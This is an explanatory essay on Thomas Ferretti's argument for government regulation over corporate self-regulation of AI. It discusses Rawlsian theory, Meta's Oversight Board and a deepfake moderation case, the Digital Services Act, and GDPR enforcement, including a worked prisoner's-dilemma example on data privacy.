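# Thomas Ferretti's "An Institutionalist Approach to AI Ethics": why government regulation should come before self-regulation

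## The article and the theory behind it

*An institutionalist approach to AI ethics* is an article by Thomas Ferretti, a philosopher who lectures in ethics and sustainable business at the University of Greenwich. He argues that in many cases democratic governments should set and enforce the moral rules for artificial intelligence (AI) through binding law, and that companies should not treat their own rules as a substitute. The article appeared online in 2021 and then, in 2022, in the journal *Moral Philosophy and Politics* (volume 9, issue 2, pages 239–265), as part of a symposium on ethics and AI guest-edited by the philosopher Mathias Risse.

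When Ferretti wrote, there were many moral rules for AI but few laws. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2023) lists voluntary codes from industry and research bodies, including the Partnership on AI's Tenets (2016), the Asilomar AI Principles (2017) and the Beijing AI Principles (2019), as well as principles that Microsoft, IBM and Google each published in the first half of 2018. Governments were slow to legislate, and several, including Singapore and Australia, wrote non-binding norms instead. The European Union proposed a regulation in 2021, but it was still a draft. In *From self-regulation to legal compliance*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2021) dated the turn to self-regulation to the years after 2004, when Facebook launched, Google sold its first shares and public worry about such firms began to spread. By December 2021, he thought the era of self-regulation was ending.

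In *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn* (2025), Jocelyn Maclure and Alexis Morin-Martel later described a "staggering number" of non-binding codes that had "seemingly failed" to improve practice inside AI organisations. This supports Ferretti's case, but his case does not depend on it, because even if a firm fully obeyed a good code, there would still be the question of who gave the firm the right to write it.

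### The division of moral labour

Ferretti starts from John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) still shapes much debate about fairness, and from Samuel Scheffler, who developed Rawls's idea of a division of moral labour. Rawls held that the standards that make an institution just differ from those that guide a person's conduct, and that the two "must be discussed separately". Daniel Halliday (2013), in *Justice, Institutions, and Luck*, calls the passage probably the most famous statement of the idea.

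These institutions make up what Rawls called the basic structure: the political constitution, the legal forms of property, the economy and, in some form, the family. Principles of justice apply to them directly. People have to support these institutions and follow their rules, but are otherwise free to live as they choose. Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania who rejects this view, calls it Institutionalism in *Limitarianism, Institutionalism, and Justice* and identifies three reasons Rawls gave for it. The basic structure has especially deep effects on people's prospects. It also shapes their characters and desires. Finally, only just institutions can preserve "background justice", without which no acceptable distribution of resources and opportunities will last.

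Taxation is a simple illustration of what background justice involves, though Ferretti mentions paying taxes only in passing, in a list with voting and stopping at red lights. Suppose a town has two bakers and most people prefer the bread of one. Thirty years later, the popular baker's children own half the high street, and her rival's children cannot afford to finish school. Nobody has cheated, and no customer could have prevented the outcome by shopping more conscientiously, because each customer sees only his own purchases. A legislature can look at the totals. It can tax large incomes and inheritances, spend the money on schools and adjust the rate when the figures change, while customers go on buying the bread they like.

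Scheffler calls this difficulty the "modern predicament". As Thomas Porter (2011) explains in a review of Scheffler's *Equality and Tradition*, people in a complex society may all follow sound rules of personal conduct and still fail to make the whole system fair. In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998, reprinted in an anthology in 2012), Liam Murphy reads Rawls as treating property and contract law, taxation and transfers as one structure, which should be judged as a whole by principles of justice. Rawls did not see the tax as a later correction to a market that exists without it.

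Moral disagreement is another reason to divide the work. In *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, a summary of his article for the blog Justice Everywhere, Ferretti stresses that members of a pluralistic society differ in moral beliefs, preferences and interests, so principles that suit one person's life may not be suitable for governing everyone's. Public institutions take responsibility for justice, and private agents can then live as they see fit, confident, in Rawls's words, that elsewhere "the necessary corrections to preserve background justice are being made". Ferretti counts businesses as private agents, whose role is mainly to maintain just institutions and follow the rules.

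### The argument in steps

Ferretti applies this theory to AI through three claims about what AI ethics needs and a comparison between governments and everyone else. The numbering below is a reconstruction from his abstract and summary.

1. Legitimate democratic processes should validate the principles of AI ethics.
2. Compliance with those principles should be stable, which means that firms keep to them reliably, including when breaking them would pay.
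3. Implementation should be as efficient as possible, with little waste and few failures of coordination.
4. Governments can in principle do all of this better than private agents. They have public procedures for settling controversial questions, they can coerce, and they can centralise information and coordinate many parties.
5. So in many cases hard regulation, meaning binding law with penalties behind it, is in principle the best instrument for securing ethical AI.
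6. Private agents who pursue the same goal by worse means delay justice at best and sustain injustice at worst.
7. So firms should obey adequate regulation where it exists. Where it does not, their ethical priority should be to help governments build it, ahead of regulating themselves.

Few people will dispute the first three steps in this general form. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which compares institutions and has to be tested case by case, for content moderation, privacy and automation among others. Step 6 is also important because, without it, someone could accept that law is the best instrument and still think that a firm should put all its effort into its own rules until the law is in place.

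The three claims can also conflict. A long public consultation may make a rule more legitimate, but a product that needs the rule may reach millions of people in the meantime. The claims themselves don't determine which should take priority in such a case.

Ferretti qualifies his conclusion with two phrases. "In many cases" limits its range. For instance, an office's rule about who may use a chatbot to draft internal memos (not Ferretti's example) is not controversial among citizens and needs no coordination between firms, so none of the three claims gives a legislature much reason to step in. "In principle (if not yet in practice)" means that he is describing what governments could do with fair procedures, working enforcement and current information. He accepts that actual governments may be unfair, absent or ineffective, so one botched AI law would not refute him.

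Comparing an ideal government with an actual company proves little, because the ideal government will do better at almost anything. A fairer test would compare it with an ideal company, one that is conscientious, candid and well informed. Such a company still could not bind its competitors, and the people living under its rules would not have chosen it. The government therefore seems to keep its advantage in legitimacy and compliance. Its advantage in efficiency is less certain, since a company will often know more about its own systems than any ministry does.

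### Do principles of justice bind firms directly?

The best-known objection to the division of moral labour is that justice applies to personal conduct as well as to institutions. Colin Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, calls Rawls's position dualism because it assigns one kind of fundamental principle to the design of institutions and another to personal conduct. He names Murphy and the philosopher G. A. Cohen as its monist critics. Murphy holds that the same fundamental principles apply to both. He thinks institutions are useful because they lighten the burden that justice would otherwise place on each person, but that this gives no reason to think they are governed by separate fundamental principles. Applied to AI, the objection would be that a company, and not only the legislature, is responsible for the fairness of its hiring software.

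In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Early Career Research Spotlight* (2019), Berkey makes the same point with a thought experiment. He imagines that tomorrow, without any change in the law, virtually every millionaire and billionaire begins to direct 90% of their income to improving the lives of people whom injustice has left badly off. Berkey agrees with the Rawlsians that it would be better still to use the money to make institutions just. But he argues that on their view this change in giving could not make the world any less unjust, however many lives it improved, and he finds this "deeply implausible". He also suspects that Institutionalism owes some of its appeal to how little it requires of people, particularly the well-off.

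Berkey's view of the millionaires is hard to reject. A Rawlsian can still say that the donors act from beneficence, a general duty to improve people's lives, which is distinct from justice. Berkey answers that if a duty rests on the same values that ground duties of justice, it is puzzling to deny that it is a duty of justice. That seems right, or at least the Rawlsian now has to explain what difference the label makes.

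Scheffler gives a different reply in his half of *The Division of Moral Labour* (2005), a symposium with Munoz-Dardé. He argues that the division is best understood as a strategy for accommodating diverse values. Justice and equality matter, but so do friendship, family and personal projects, and a person who judged every choice by its effect on the worst-off would have little time or energy for the others. If institutions carry the main burden of justice, she can honour these other values without neglecting justice. Scheffler adds that the division does not excuse economic self-interest or justify acquisitiveness, so his argument would not support Berkey's millionaires if all they wanted was to keep their money.

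Scheffler's reply helps Ferretti less than it first appears, because it fits people better than companies. A software company has no daughter, garden or religion, and the claim that it needs room for its own values against the demands of justice sounds rather like the justification of self-interest that Scheffler disowns. Ferretti has a stronger argument in the disagreement between people. When a company builds its own idea of fairness into a product that millions use, it applies that idea to many people who reject it. This is a reason for public rules whether or not companies have values that deserve protection.

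The reply also assumes that the basic structure secures background justice, which in Porter's account is why individuals are free to attend to their own lives. Berkey's examples come from a world where institutions don't secure it. Ferretti concedes that private agents must take on more responsibility when governments fail, so his position is closer to his critics' than one would expect from the labels.

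Murphy could accept most of Ferretti's argument as it stands. The seven steps require only that governments be better at the job, not that institutions and individuals be subject to different fundamental principles. A monist who sees the division of labour as a practical convenience can agree with that. But if governments have priority because they are the best instrument, that priority seems to depend on the facts. Does it lapse if a company would do better in a particular case?

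In an interview for the Blog of the APA, Berkey compares two uses of a large donation. It could fund a political campaign that would make institutions much more just if it succeeded but is almost certain to fail, or an organisation that reliably improves the lives of unjustly disadvantaged people. He thinks the second does more for justice. An AI company might face a similar choice between lobbying for a bill that is almost certain to fail and fixing a discriminatory product. Berkey's reasoning suggests that it should fix the product if the only question is which does more good.

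Still, government regulation does not always lose its priority. The argument from efficiency depends on results, so it favours a company that can coordinate a technical fix faster than a regulator can. But legitimacy requires more than good results. A company may write wiser rules on a contested question than a parliament would and still lack the standing to impose them. Compliance would also become unstable if every firm could set the law aside whenever it thought it would do better, because firms would find reasons to think so.

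So the priority of government regulation is only partly instrumental. A company that can do better than an adequate law has good reason to do more than the law requires, and Ferretti's argument doesn't forbid this, but the company may not substitute its own judgement for the law.

### Is AI part of the basic structure?

So far this section has treated companies as private agents who live under the basic structure. Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, gives reasons to doubt that all of their products fall outside that structure. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that the basic structure consists of sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology together produce stable practices, and that AI increasingly shapes these systems. Software now helps decide who gets bail, welfare or a loan, and it changes these practices as well as speeding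 them up. In an example Gabriel borrows from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, a credit-scoring system that labels someone a risk makes their loan more expensive, which makes them more likely to default.

Gabriel finds in Rawls two grounds for applying principles of distributive justice to a practice, and he thinks AI systems of this sort meet both. They mediate background justice, because they turn people's past choices into future opportunities and can compound inequality in doing so. They also have a "profound and pervasive impact" on life chances. Developers would then have to test such systems before deployment and explain their performance in plain language. Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only where they most benefit the least advantaged, so a system would also have to make the worst-off as well off as any other possible design could, rather than just improve on the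 status quo.

Gabriel is more cautious about search engines and recommendation systems. He thinks their effects on people are profound enough, but it is less clear that background justice depends on them. Even so, systems outside the basic structure must remain compatible with justice, and the groups that build new technology plausibly have a duty to support just institutions and not to subvert them. Ferretti asks firms to accept a very similar duty.

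For systems inside the basic structure, however, the gap exists even within Rawls's own theory. Berkey notes that even on Rawls's view, anyone who has a role in a basic institution must be guided by the principles of justice when acting in that role. A tax official, for example, cannot leave fairness to others. If welfare software belongs to the basic structure, the engineers who design it seem more like the tax official than the baker, and they would have duties beyond obeying the law.

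In *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, the political philosopher Ted Lechterman describes a dispute over how principles of justice apply to AI. He writes that theories of the division need "at best, a major upgrade, and at worst, a new operating system". Some writers want principles of political morality to apply directly to AI models or to those who make them. On this view, a foundation model, a large general-purpose system on which many products run, must itself promote equality, or its training must include public input. The traditional view is that technology itself cannot be part of the basic structure, and that principles of justice apply to it only through the institutions that use or regulate it. Lechterman observes that, on the traditional view, a company that tries to regulate itself by such principles may commit an "illegitimate privatization of public responsibilities".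 He also reports the counterargument that, without a wider idea of the basic structure, it is hard to see how to answer the claims of justice that AI raises.

Part of this dispute disappears once we separate what justice applies to from who decides what it requires. Even if Gabriel is right that welfare software must serve the worst-off, people will still disagree about who the worst-off are and what serves them, and a company has no more right to settle that than it had before. Ferretti can therefore accept Gabriel's claim and keep his own first step, that democratic processes should validate the principles. But for these systems, he cannot keep the simple view of the firm as a private party that meets its duties of justice by supporting good laws and obeying them. A statute may forbid a welfare agency's software to discriminate and still leave its designers with many choices about thresholds,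 data and appeals. In *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, Salla Westerstrand (2025) also works from Rawls's basic structure and likewise concludes that regulation alone cannot meet the challenges such systems pose.

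## Facebook's content moderation and the argument from legitimacy

Ferretti's claim about democratic legitimacy matters most where people disagree about the principles of AI ethics. His example is Facebook. As he describes it for Justice Everywhere, Facebook uses neural networks to classify every post and picture and determine whether it appears or is removed as terrorist propaganda, fake news, harassment or hate speech. Few people defend some of this material, but when Facebook removes content many people consider harmless, it may undermine free speech, because a few platforms can now amplify or silence speakers on a huge scale.

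Teams inside Facebook write the rules, engineers check that they are workable, and software and human moderators apply them. Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, quotes the legal scholar Evelyn Douek as saying that Facebook makes more decisions about speech in a day than the US Supreme Court has made in its history. No staff could read everything that is posted. According to *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, algorithms do much of the preliminary sorting and pass unclear or sensitive cases to people. In theory this gives moderators more time for hard decisions, but in practice it does not always do so.

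### One disputed video

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video of a Labour councillor in Scotland. In it, she appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. The sound does not quite match her face, and the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) treats the video as a fabrication, apparently made with AI. The same album included a photograph of her and several other named women at a protest against the far right. The video and photograph together received more than 5,000 views.

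The councillor and another person reported the video as bullying. Meta, which owns Facebook, uses automated systems to decide which reports a human should read first, and they did not prioritise this one. Both appealed, and again no human looked at it. The other person then went to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review such decisions.

Meta's experts examined the video only when the Board raised the case, and they decided that it could stay up without an AI label. The Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026) sets out their reasons, and Meta (2026) gave most of them in its own notice. Meta's ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" protects private adults, and the councillor is a public figure. Meta read the line about rape as referring to some refugees, not all or most of them. The misinformation rule covers falsehoods likely to contribute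 directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. Meta decided against a label because it thought the video was satire, few people had reacted to it, and there was no election or crisis at the time.

On 17 September 2026, ten months after the post, the Board overruled Meta. Most members thought the video accused refugees, as a group, of serious crimes, which Meta's Hateful Conduct policy forbids. A minority thought that it targeted the councillor's supposed opinions and that political speech deserves more protection. The members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. A majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label, some preferred a milder label, and others would have removed it anyway.

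This disagreement is hard to blame on ignorance or bad faith. The members applied the same rules to the same video, and they sit on the Board because they have experience with such questions.

### The argument, premise by premise

Ferretti's argument, as reconstructed from his summary, starts from this kind of disagreement. Reasonable people differ about which speech is harmful, and more information will not always lead them to agree. Two people may agree on every fact about the video, yet one thinks it defames refugees and the other thinks it mocks a politician.

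A platform that settles the question exercises power over both of them. The refugees whom the video insults may never have had an account, and the councillor would gain nothing by closing hers, since the video would still be there. So it is not enough to reply that Facebook's users accepted its rules and can leave. It is still unsettled what kind of power this is. Greene and Gilbert (2024) argue in *Social Media and Mass Empowerment* that two existing models, sovereign power and structural power, do not fit companies like Meta. The argument from legitimacy probably doesn't need a model, provided that Meta's choices affect what very many people see and that those people cannot easily avoid or reverse them.

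Such power needs a procedure that the people subject to it have reason to accept. Suppose Meta had removed the video on the first day, for the same reasons the Board later gave. The person who posted it could still ask why Meta's idea of hate speech should prevail over anyone else's. Meta could reply that it owns the website, but that is a weak answer if much of the town's political debate happens there.

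Democratic government has a better claim to legitimacy, because citizens who lose an argument about a law can try to elect people who will change it. Ferretti adds that governments can better secure publicity, transparency and accountability. Roughly, this means that everyone can read the rule and the reasons for it, outsiders can see how officials apply it, and someone can make those officials answer for what they do. If a firm cannot offer this, a public procedure should choose the principles of moderation, though Ferretti says only that it "should perhaps" do so. His conclusion does not extend to decisions about individual posts, such as the councillor's video, which parliaments will not and should not vote on.

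### Meta's Oversight Board as a rival procedure

Meta can reply that it does have a procedure. The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) let Meta choose the first co-chairs, who then selected the other founding members together with Meta. Today a committee of the Board proposes new members and the whole Board votes on them. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), managers then formally appoint them. These managers are also trustees of the trust that funds the Board, and Meta selects the trustees. Meta also provides the money. It committed to at least six years of funding in advance, cannot take back what it has given, and decides on later funding after reading the trust's reports. Nobody may remove a member over a decision about content.

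This gives the members a good deal of independence. Judges still rule against the presidents who appointed them. The more serious problem is that the members can decide very little.

The Board's ruling on a case binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law, and Meta has seven days to comply. In the councillor's case, Meta promised to comply months before it knew the result. Meta also looks for identical posts in a similar context, and acts on them if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board's recommendations about the rules themselves are not binding. Meta must respond to them within 60 days but can reject them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that in September the Board ordered Meta to remove the councillor's video and a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner, and also made nine recommendations.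 The Board could have the two videos taken down but could not change the labelling rules it had just found inadequate. It must judge the next case by Meta's policies and values too, with particular attention to human rights norms on free expression.

Meta, meanwhile, can rewrite the rules. In 2025 it pledged to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, and it began replacing its outside fact-checkers in the United States. In its *Multiple Case Decision*, the Oversight Board could only recommend that Meta study how well Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts, had worked on other platforms. The Board's work has since widened. In December 2026, in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, it took up the disabling of an entire Instagram account, though it was still reviewing something Meta had already done.

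The Board does well on publicity because it publishes its reasons, including dissents, although it deliberates in private and may keep the names of panel members secret. Meta's everyday moderation is less transparent. In October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for wrongly acting against the account of "No Kings", an American protest movement, before the midterm elections, and against the advertising accounts of Brazil's President Lula during his campaign. They added that Meta had not yet published metrics on how well its election enforcement works. Meta blamed technical glitches while critics complained of suppression (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*), and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

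Accountability is the Board's weakest point. Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019) noted that the Board had no way to enforce its decisions and no guarantee that Facebook's leaders would keep their commitment. The current bylaws offer some protection, since Meta needs two-thirds of the Board's members to consent before removing a power it has granted the Board. Users have no such veto, and they cannot vote out the Board or the people who write Meta's rules.

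A law article, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, accepts that the Board has acquired considerable legitimacy but argues that politics now rewards formalistic oversight detached from any substantive goal. On this view, general calls for "more legitimate" moderation are too vague. The warning also applies to Ferretti, because the Board is legitimate if that requires only a hearing and a written opinion, but not if people who live under the rules must have some way of changing them.

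### What the Digital Services Act decides

The European Union comes closer to the stricter standard. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted its Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. The Act leaves the definition of illegal speech to other EU law and national law, so legislatures still decide. Platforms must give users ways to report illegal content and to contest moderation decisions. In October 2025, the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, raised concerns about how Facebook and Instagram handled both reports and appeals. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made Meta's promised improvements legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

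The Act also covers risks that no single complaint would reveal. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published three days later, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk from scam advertisements, some of which use AI to impersonate public figures. The Commission, a public body, gives its reasons, and Meta may inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reported another preliminary finding, about features that encourage compulsive use.

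Britain has its own Online Safety Act, so the DSA did not help the Scottish councillor. If she had been Irish, Meta could not have left her appeal to software alone, because Article 20 of the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints. It is less certain that Meta would have removed the video. Meta would have risked liability by ignoring her report if the video broke Irish law, but if the video was lawful, the outcome would have depended on Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, as it did in Scotland.

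Much disputed speech is lawful. For this speech, the DSA gives democratic backing to the moderation procedure but leaves the company to decide much of what to allow. On Ferretti's argument this seems incomplete, but there are reasons not to regulate further.

### Three objections

One reason not to let governments regulate content moderation is that a government with the power to decide which speech is harmful may use it against its critics. Unlike Meta, it can also put people in prison. Howard describes a position common among American liberals, who want platforms to moderate vigorously but think it wrong, or too dangerous, for the state to make them. The prevailing reading of the First Amendment is largely consistent with this position.

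Ferretti can answer that democratic procedures include courts and constitutional rights, and that a state can regulate how platforms decide without listing forbidden opinions. He can add that the state can influence moderation even without a law. Howard thinks officials may press companies to moderate even where they may not compel them, and a minister's private phone call lacks the publicity of a statute. This reply seems good enough for Europe. In the United States, where the legislature could not enact most rules against hateful speech, the legitimacy argument supports much less, perhaps only rules of procedure.

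If public procedures should settle what is harmful, and American law permits hate speech, the argument from legitimacy might even seem to require Facebook to permit it too. The philosopher Matthew Kramer holds that large platforms are public forums and owe their users the same neutrality as the state. Howard replies that Facebook would then have to carry pornography. He also points out that a state may refrain from banning hate speech because it fears the abuse of its own power, a reason that applies much less to a company that can only delete posts. That seems right, so a law that permits some kind of speech is not a public finding that the speech is harmless.

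Howard's own theory is a more direct challenge, because it gives platforms duties that apply even without legislation. He argues that a platform must remove dangerous speech once it knows about it, just as you must pull a drowning person from a pond if you can do so without undue burden. A platform also provides a space where people foreseeably do wrong. Howard compares it to the owner of a parking garage who refuses to install proper lighting, and concludes that platforms must actively look for wrongful speech or become complicit in it. The duty is stricter when a platform's algorithms spread the speech to more people. Some posts, such as a confused person's doubts about climate change, do harm only when the platform gathers and promotes thousands of them, so it may be enough for the platform to stop promoting them.

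All of this can be true even if Meta has no authority to decide what counts as wrongful. Howard leaves open which speech is wrongful, saying that people who disagree about it can still accept his framework. A platform can delete a call to murder without a vote, but Ferretti is worried about content whose harmfulness people dispute. Howard's objection still has some force in those cases, because leaving the councillor's video up was also a decision, and if Meta's software recommended the video to anyone, Meta added to whatever harm it did. But where the public has not settled the matter, Meta can choose to label content or stop recommending it instead of removing it.

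The third objection is that Facebook has users almost everywhere, and the British Parliament does not represent people outside Britain who see the video or are insulted by it. National laws can solve part of this problem, because Meta can block a post in the countries where it is illegal and leave it up elsewhere. But this does little to help people whose governments are authoritarian.

In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the same symposium as Ferretti's article, Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that the present mixture of national regulation, corporate self-regulation and non-binding international guidelines is unlikely to make global AI governance even minimally democratic or fair. They set out what an adequate theory would have to consider, including the relationship between authorised and mandated bodies and the difference between making law and making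 policy, but they do not design a replacement. Their points can be applied to Facebook, although they do not do so themselves. The Commission carries out a law that an elected parliament helped to pass, whereas the Oversight Board gets its mandate from Meta.

The obvious reply is that a Brazilian, who has no vote in Brussels, has none at Meta either. The Oversight Board has one advantage over a national legislature, since it must draw members from seven world regions and include someone from the affected region on each standard panel. But the people of those regions did not choose these members. Ferretti's comparison therefore holds within a democratic country. For rules that apply worldwide, neither a national government nor Meta has the legitimacy the argument requires, and "in principle" has to refer to international institutions that do not yet exist.

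### Does legitimacy require legislation?

Ferretti may not always have a parliament in mind. In *The Ethics and Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for the London School of Economics, he asks for procedures "that everyone could agree on". His examples are consultations led by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; the Montreal Declaration, a statement of AI principles developed through public deliberation; and initiatives by governments in Britain, Canada and Europe. None of these has to end in a law. International consultation might also give a voice to people whom national legislatures leave out.

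But if a well-run consultation makes a rule legitimate, a company like Meta could in principle run one too, and the government's advantage becomes a matter of degree. The Board invited public comments on the councillor's case for two weeks. Facebook also once tried to let its users vote on some policy decisions, according to Axios, though it struggled to get them to take part.

The solution is probably to separate the drafting of principles from the authority to impose them. A consultation may be better than a parliamentary committee at finding wording that people with opposed views can accept. But its organisers usually decide who takes part and what they discuss, and no one has to follow the result. *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn* calls for binding regulation partly because non-binding codes have failed to change practice. If Meta adopts a consultation's advice because it likes the advice,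 the rule still rests on Meta's authority.

Legitimacy does seem to require law at some point, because an accountable public body has to settle who may make the rules, within what limits, and how the people affected can challenge them. It does not require a statute for every rule about deepfakes, since a parliament could delegate the details to a regulator, a citizens' panel or even the Oversight Board. The Board would then have an authority that Meta cannot give it, and voters could elect a parliament that took that authority away.

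## Privacy and automation: the arguments from compliance and coordination

A fair procedure for choosing rules does little good if companies ignore the rules. Ferretti's second claim, that compliance should be stable, addresses this problem. His example is privacy. AI puts privacy at greater risk because it makes large and sensitive datasets, such as medical records, easier to analyse and exploit, as Ferretti notes in his essay for the London School of Economics.

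A company that promises to protect its users' data will probably do so as long as the promise attracts customers. But users cannot see what happens on the company's servers, so it may lose nothing if it secretly breaks the promise. Ferretti thinks governments can protect privacy better because they can coerce a whole industry. His summary on Justice Everywhere covers privacy in only half a sentence, so the example that follows has been added for illustration, and its numbers are invented.

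### Two firms and a fine

Two firms sell similar AI assistants. Each can protect its users' data or neglect it, for instance by selling it to advertisers. One firm's earnings depend on what both of them do:

| | Rival protects data | Rival neglects data |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects data | 50 | 30 |
| Firm neglects data | 60 | 40 |

If the rival protects data, the firm earns 60 by neglecting it and 50 by protecting it. If the rival neglects data, the firm earns 40 by neglecting it too and 30 by protecting it. Each firm earns 10 more by neglecting data, whatever the other does, so both neglect it and earn 40, though each would earn 50 if both protected it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A joint pledge to protect data does not change these payoffs, and a firm that keeps the pledge out of conscience earns half as much as a rival that breaks it.

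Now suppose a law imposes a fine of 25 for neglect. If the regulator catches and fines an offender half the time, neglect costs 12.5 on average, more than the 10 it brings in, so both firms do better to protect the data. If the regulator succeeds only three times in ten, the average cost is 7.5 and both firms continue to neglect the data. A fine of this size deters neglect only if the probability of being caught and fined is above 0.4. Under the badly enforced law, each firm ends up with 32.5 on average, which is less than it would have with no law, and users are no safer.

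Self-regulation may not always collapse, because firms compete year after year. Each could protect data for as long as the other does, then neglect it for good once the other cheats. Cheating would earn a firm an extra 10 this year but lose it 10 in every later year. A firm that values each year's earnings at least half as much as the previous year's would then have no reason to cheat.

This works best among a few firms that can watch each other, but data misuse is easy to hide. The punishment is also strange, because the second firm responds to the neglect of one group of users by neglecting another. Ferretti may partly have this in mind when he says that governments have "safer" means of coercion. A fine penalizes the offender, who can appeal, and does not harm other firms' users.

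Even weak enforcement can help if firms have some scruples. If the probability of enforcement is 0.3, the law reduces the gain from neglecting data from 10 to 2.5. Managers who would give up 5 to honor their users' trust will neglect the data without the law and protect it with the law. Without those scruples, they would neglect the data even with the law, because they would still gain 2.5.

### How often European regulators impose fines

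The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a good test of the example. Since May 2018 it has let national data protection authorities impose heavy fines, but they seldom do. The campaign group noyb, run by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calculated in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that 1.3% of the cases before these authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The share ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands. In Ireland, where Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft have their European bases, it was 0.26%.

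If the firm in the example had a 1.3% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed 769, or about 77 times what the firm gains by neglect. But 1.3% is the share of cases that end in a fine, and a violator's chance of being fined could differ. It could be higher because some complaints concern companies that did nothing wrong, or lower because many violations never reach an authority. Authorities can also order a company to change its conduct without fining it.

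noyb's own comparison is less careful. It sets the 378 fines that the Spanish authority issued in 2022, a year in which it received 15,128 complaints, against Spain's 3.7 million speeding tickets. A speed camera supplies the proof before anyone opens a file, whereas a complaint is only an allegation. Still, the group has a point about simple breaches such as unlawful cookie banners, which an authority could handle in a standard way.

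A rare fine can deter if it is large enough, and some have been very large. The law firm CMS (2026) counts about €6.11 billion in fines since 2018. The average is about €2.28 million, but a few exceptional cases raise it, above all the Irish authority's €1.2 billion fine against Meta. According to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the group's legal work has led to €2 billion in fines, many of them still uncollected because of appeals. These delays weaken deterrence, since a company may not have to pay for years, and then only if a court upholds the fine.

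Some evidence suggests that fines change behaviour. In a survey of data protection professionals by noyb, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that even fines against other organisations would influence their company. That fits the example, because a fine against a competitor makes a company's own risk look larger. But these are opinions, not observations of what companies did, and a campaign group collected them from people whose advice becomes more valuable when fines are common.

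Some data protection authorities blame their budgets for how rarely they impose fines. noyb thinks the real shortage is of political will, because the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. It adds that its two largest cases against Meta had to go to the European board of data protection authorities before the Irish authority imposed fines of almost €1.6 billion. noyb was a party to those cases and is hardly neutral, but its account suggests a difficulty for Ferretti. A country that is home to large technology companies may fear losing them to a more lenient neighbour, which gives it its own reason to neglect privacy. The EU addressed this by putting a joint board above the national authorities, which is again hard regulation, but at the European level.

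By noyb's count, almost 40% of the value of all GDPR fines up to 2023 came from its own litigation. The group has about twenty staff. So the public system has relied heavily on a private organisation to make it work. Ferretti could still welcome this, since noyb uses the law rather than trying to replace it.

The GDPR's record in its first years is poor, but that does not favour voluntary promises, because a purely voluntary promise carries no fine at all. The record does count against the idea that a government has secured compliance once it has passed a law.

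### Promises too vague to break

In the example, both firms know what protecting data means, but real promises are often so vague that a company can keep them by choosing a convenient interpretation. Maclure and Morin-Martel add to Ferretti's argument here in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*. They start with how organisations make decisions and prioritise the design of those organisations over teaching good principles to individual practitioners. They conclude that such reforms must be backed by binding law, partly to motivate organisations and partly to give high-level principles a definite meaning.

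Consent to web tracking illustrates the point about definite meaning, although the example is not from Ferretti's paper. Almost every company agrees that it should ask before it tracks people. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), an international comparison of web tracking, describes a case that the data protection authority of Lower Saxony brought against a web publisher. The publisher's visitors could choose between "Accept all", "Accept & close x" and "Settings". The administrative court in Hannover held that offering these options was not enough for valid consent. Before the ruling, the publisher could claim, perhaps sincerely, that it had asked for consent.

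The text of the GDPR left the matter open until an authority chose to bring the case and a court decided it. A law that nobody enforces may therefore stay nearly as vague as a code of ethics.

Governments also make vague promises, mostly to one another. Floridi describes several in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026). Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. Summits in Seoul and Paris produced further statements, and in 2026 eighty-eight countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration. None of these is binding. Floridi compares them to money that a central bank prints without any growth in output. Each new declaration carries less weight because fewer people expect anything to follow from it. Governments sign because signing commits them to nothing and refusing looks bad, so their incentives don't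 change.

Floridi thinks such declarations can be worse than nothing, because they let the public believe somebody is in charge, which weakens the demand for real law. He makes an exception for non-binding rules that lead to binding ones, as decades of data protection guidelines led to the GDPR. To recognise these in advance, he would look for a review date, a timetable for binding rules, named parties with specific responsibilities, and a duty to monitor or report. The summit declarations mostly fail this test. He makes the same criticism of AI companies' safety protocols and scaling commitments, which the companies adopt voluntarily and assess themselves.

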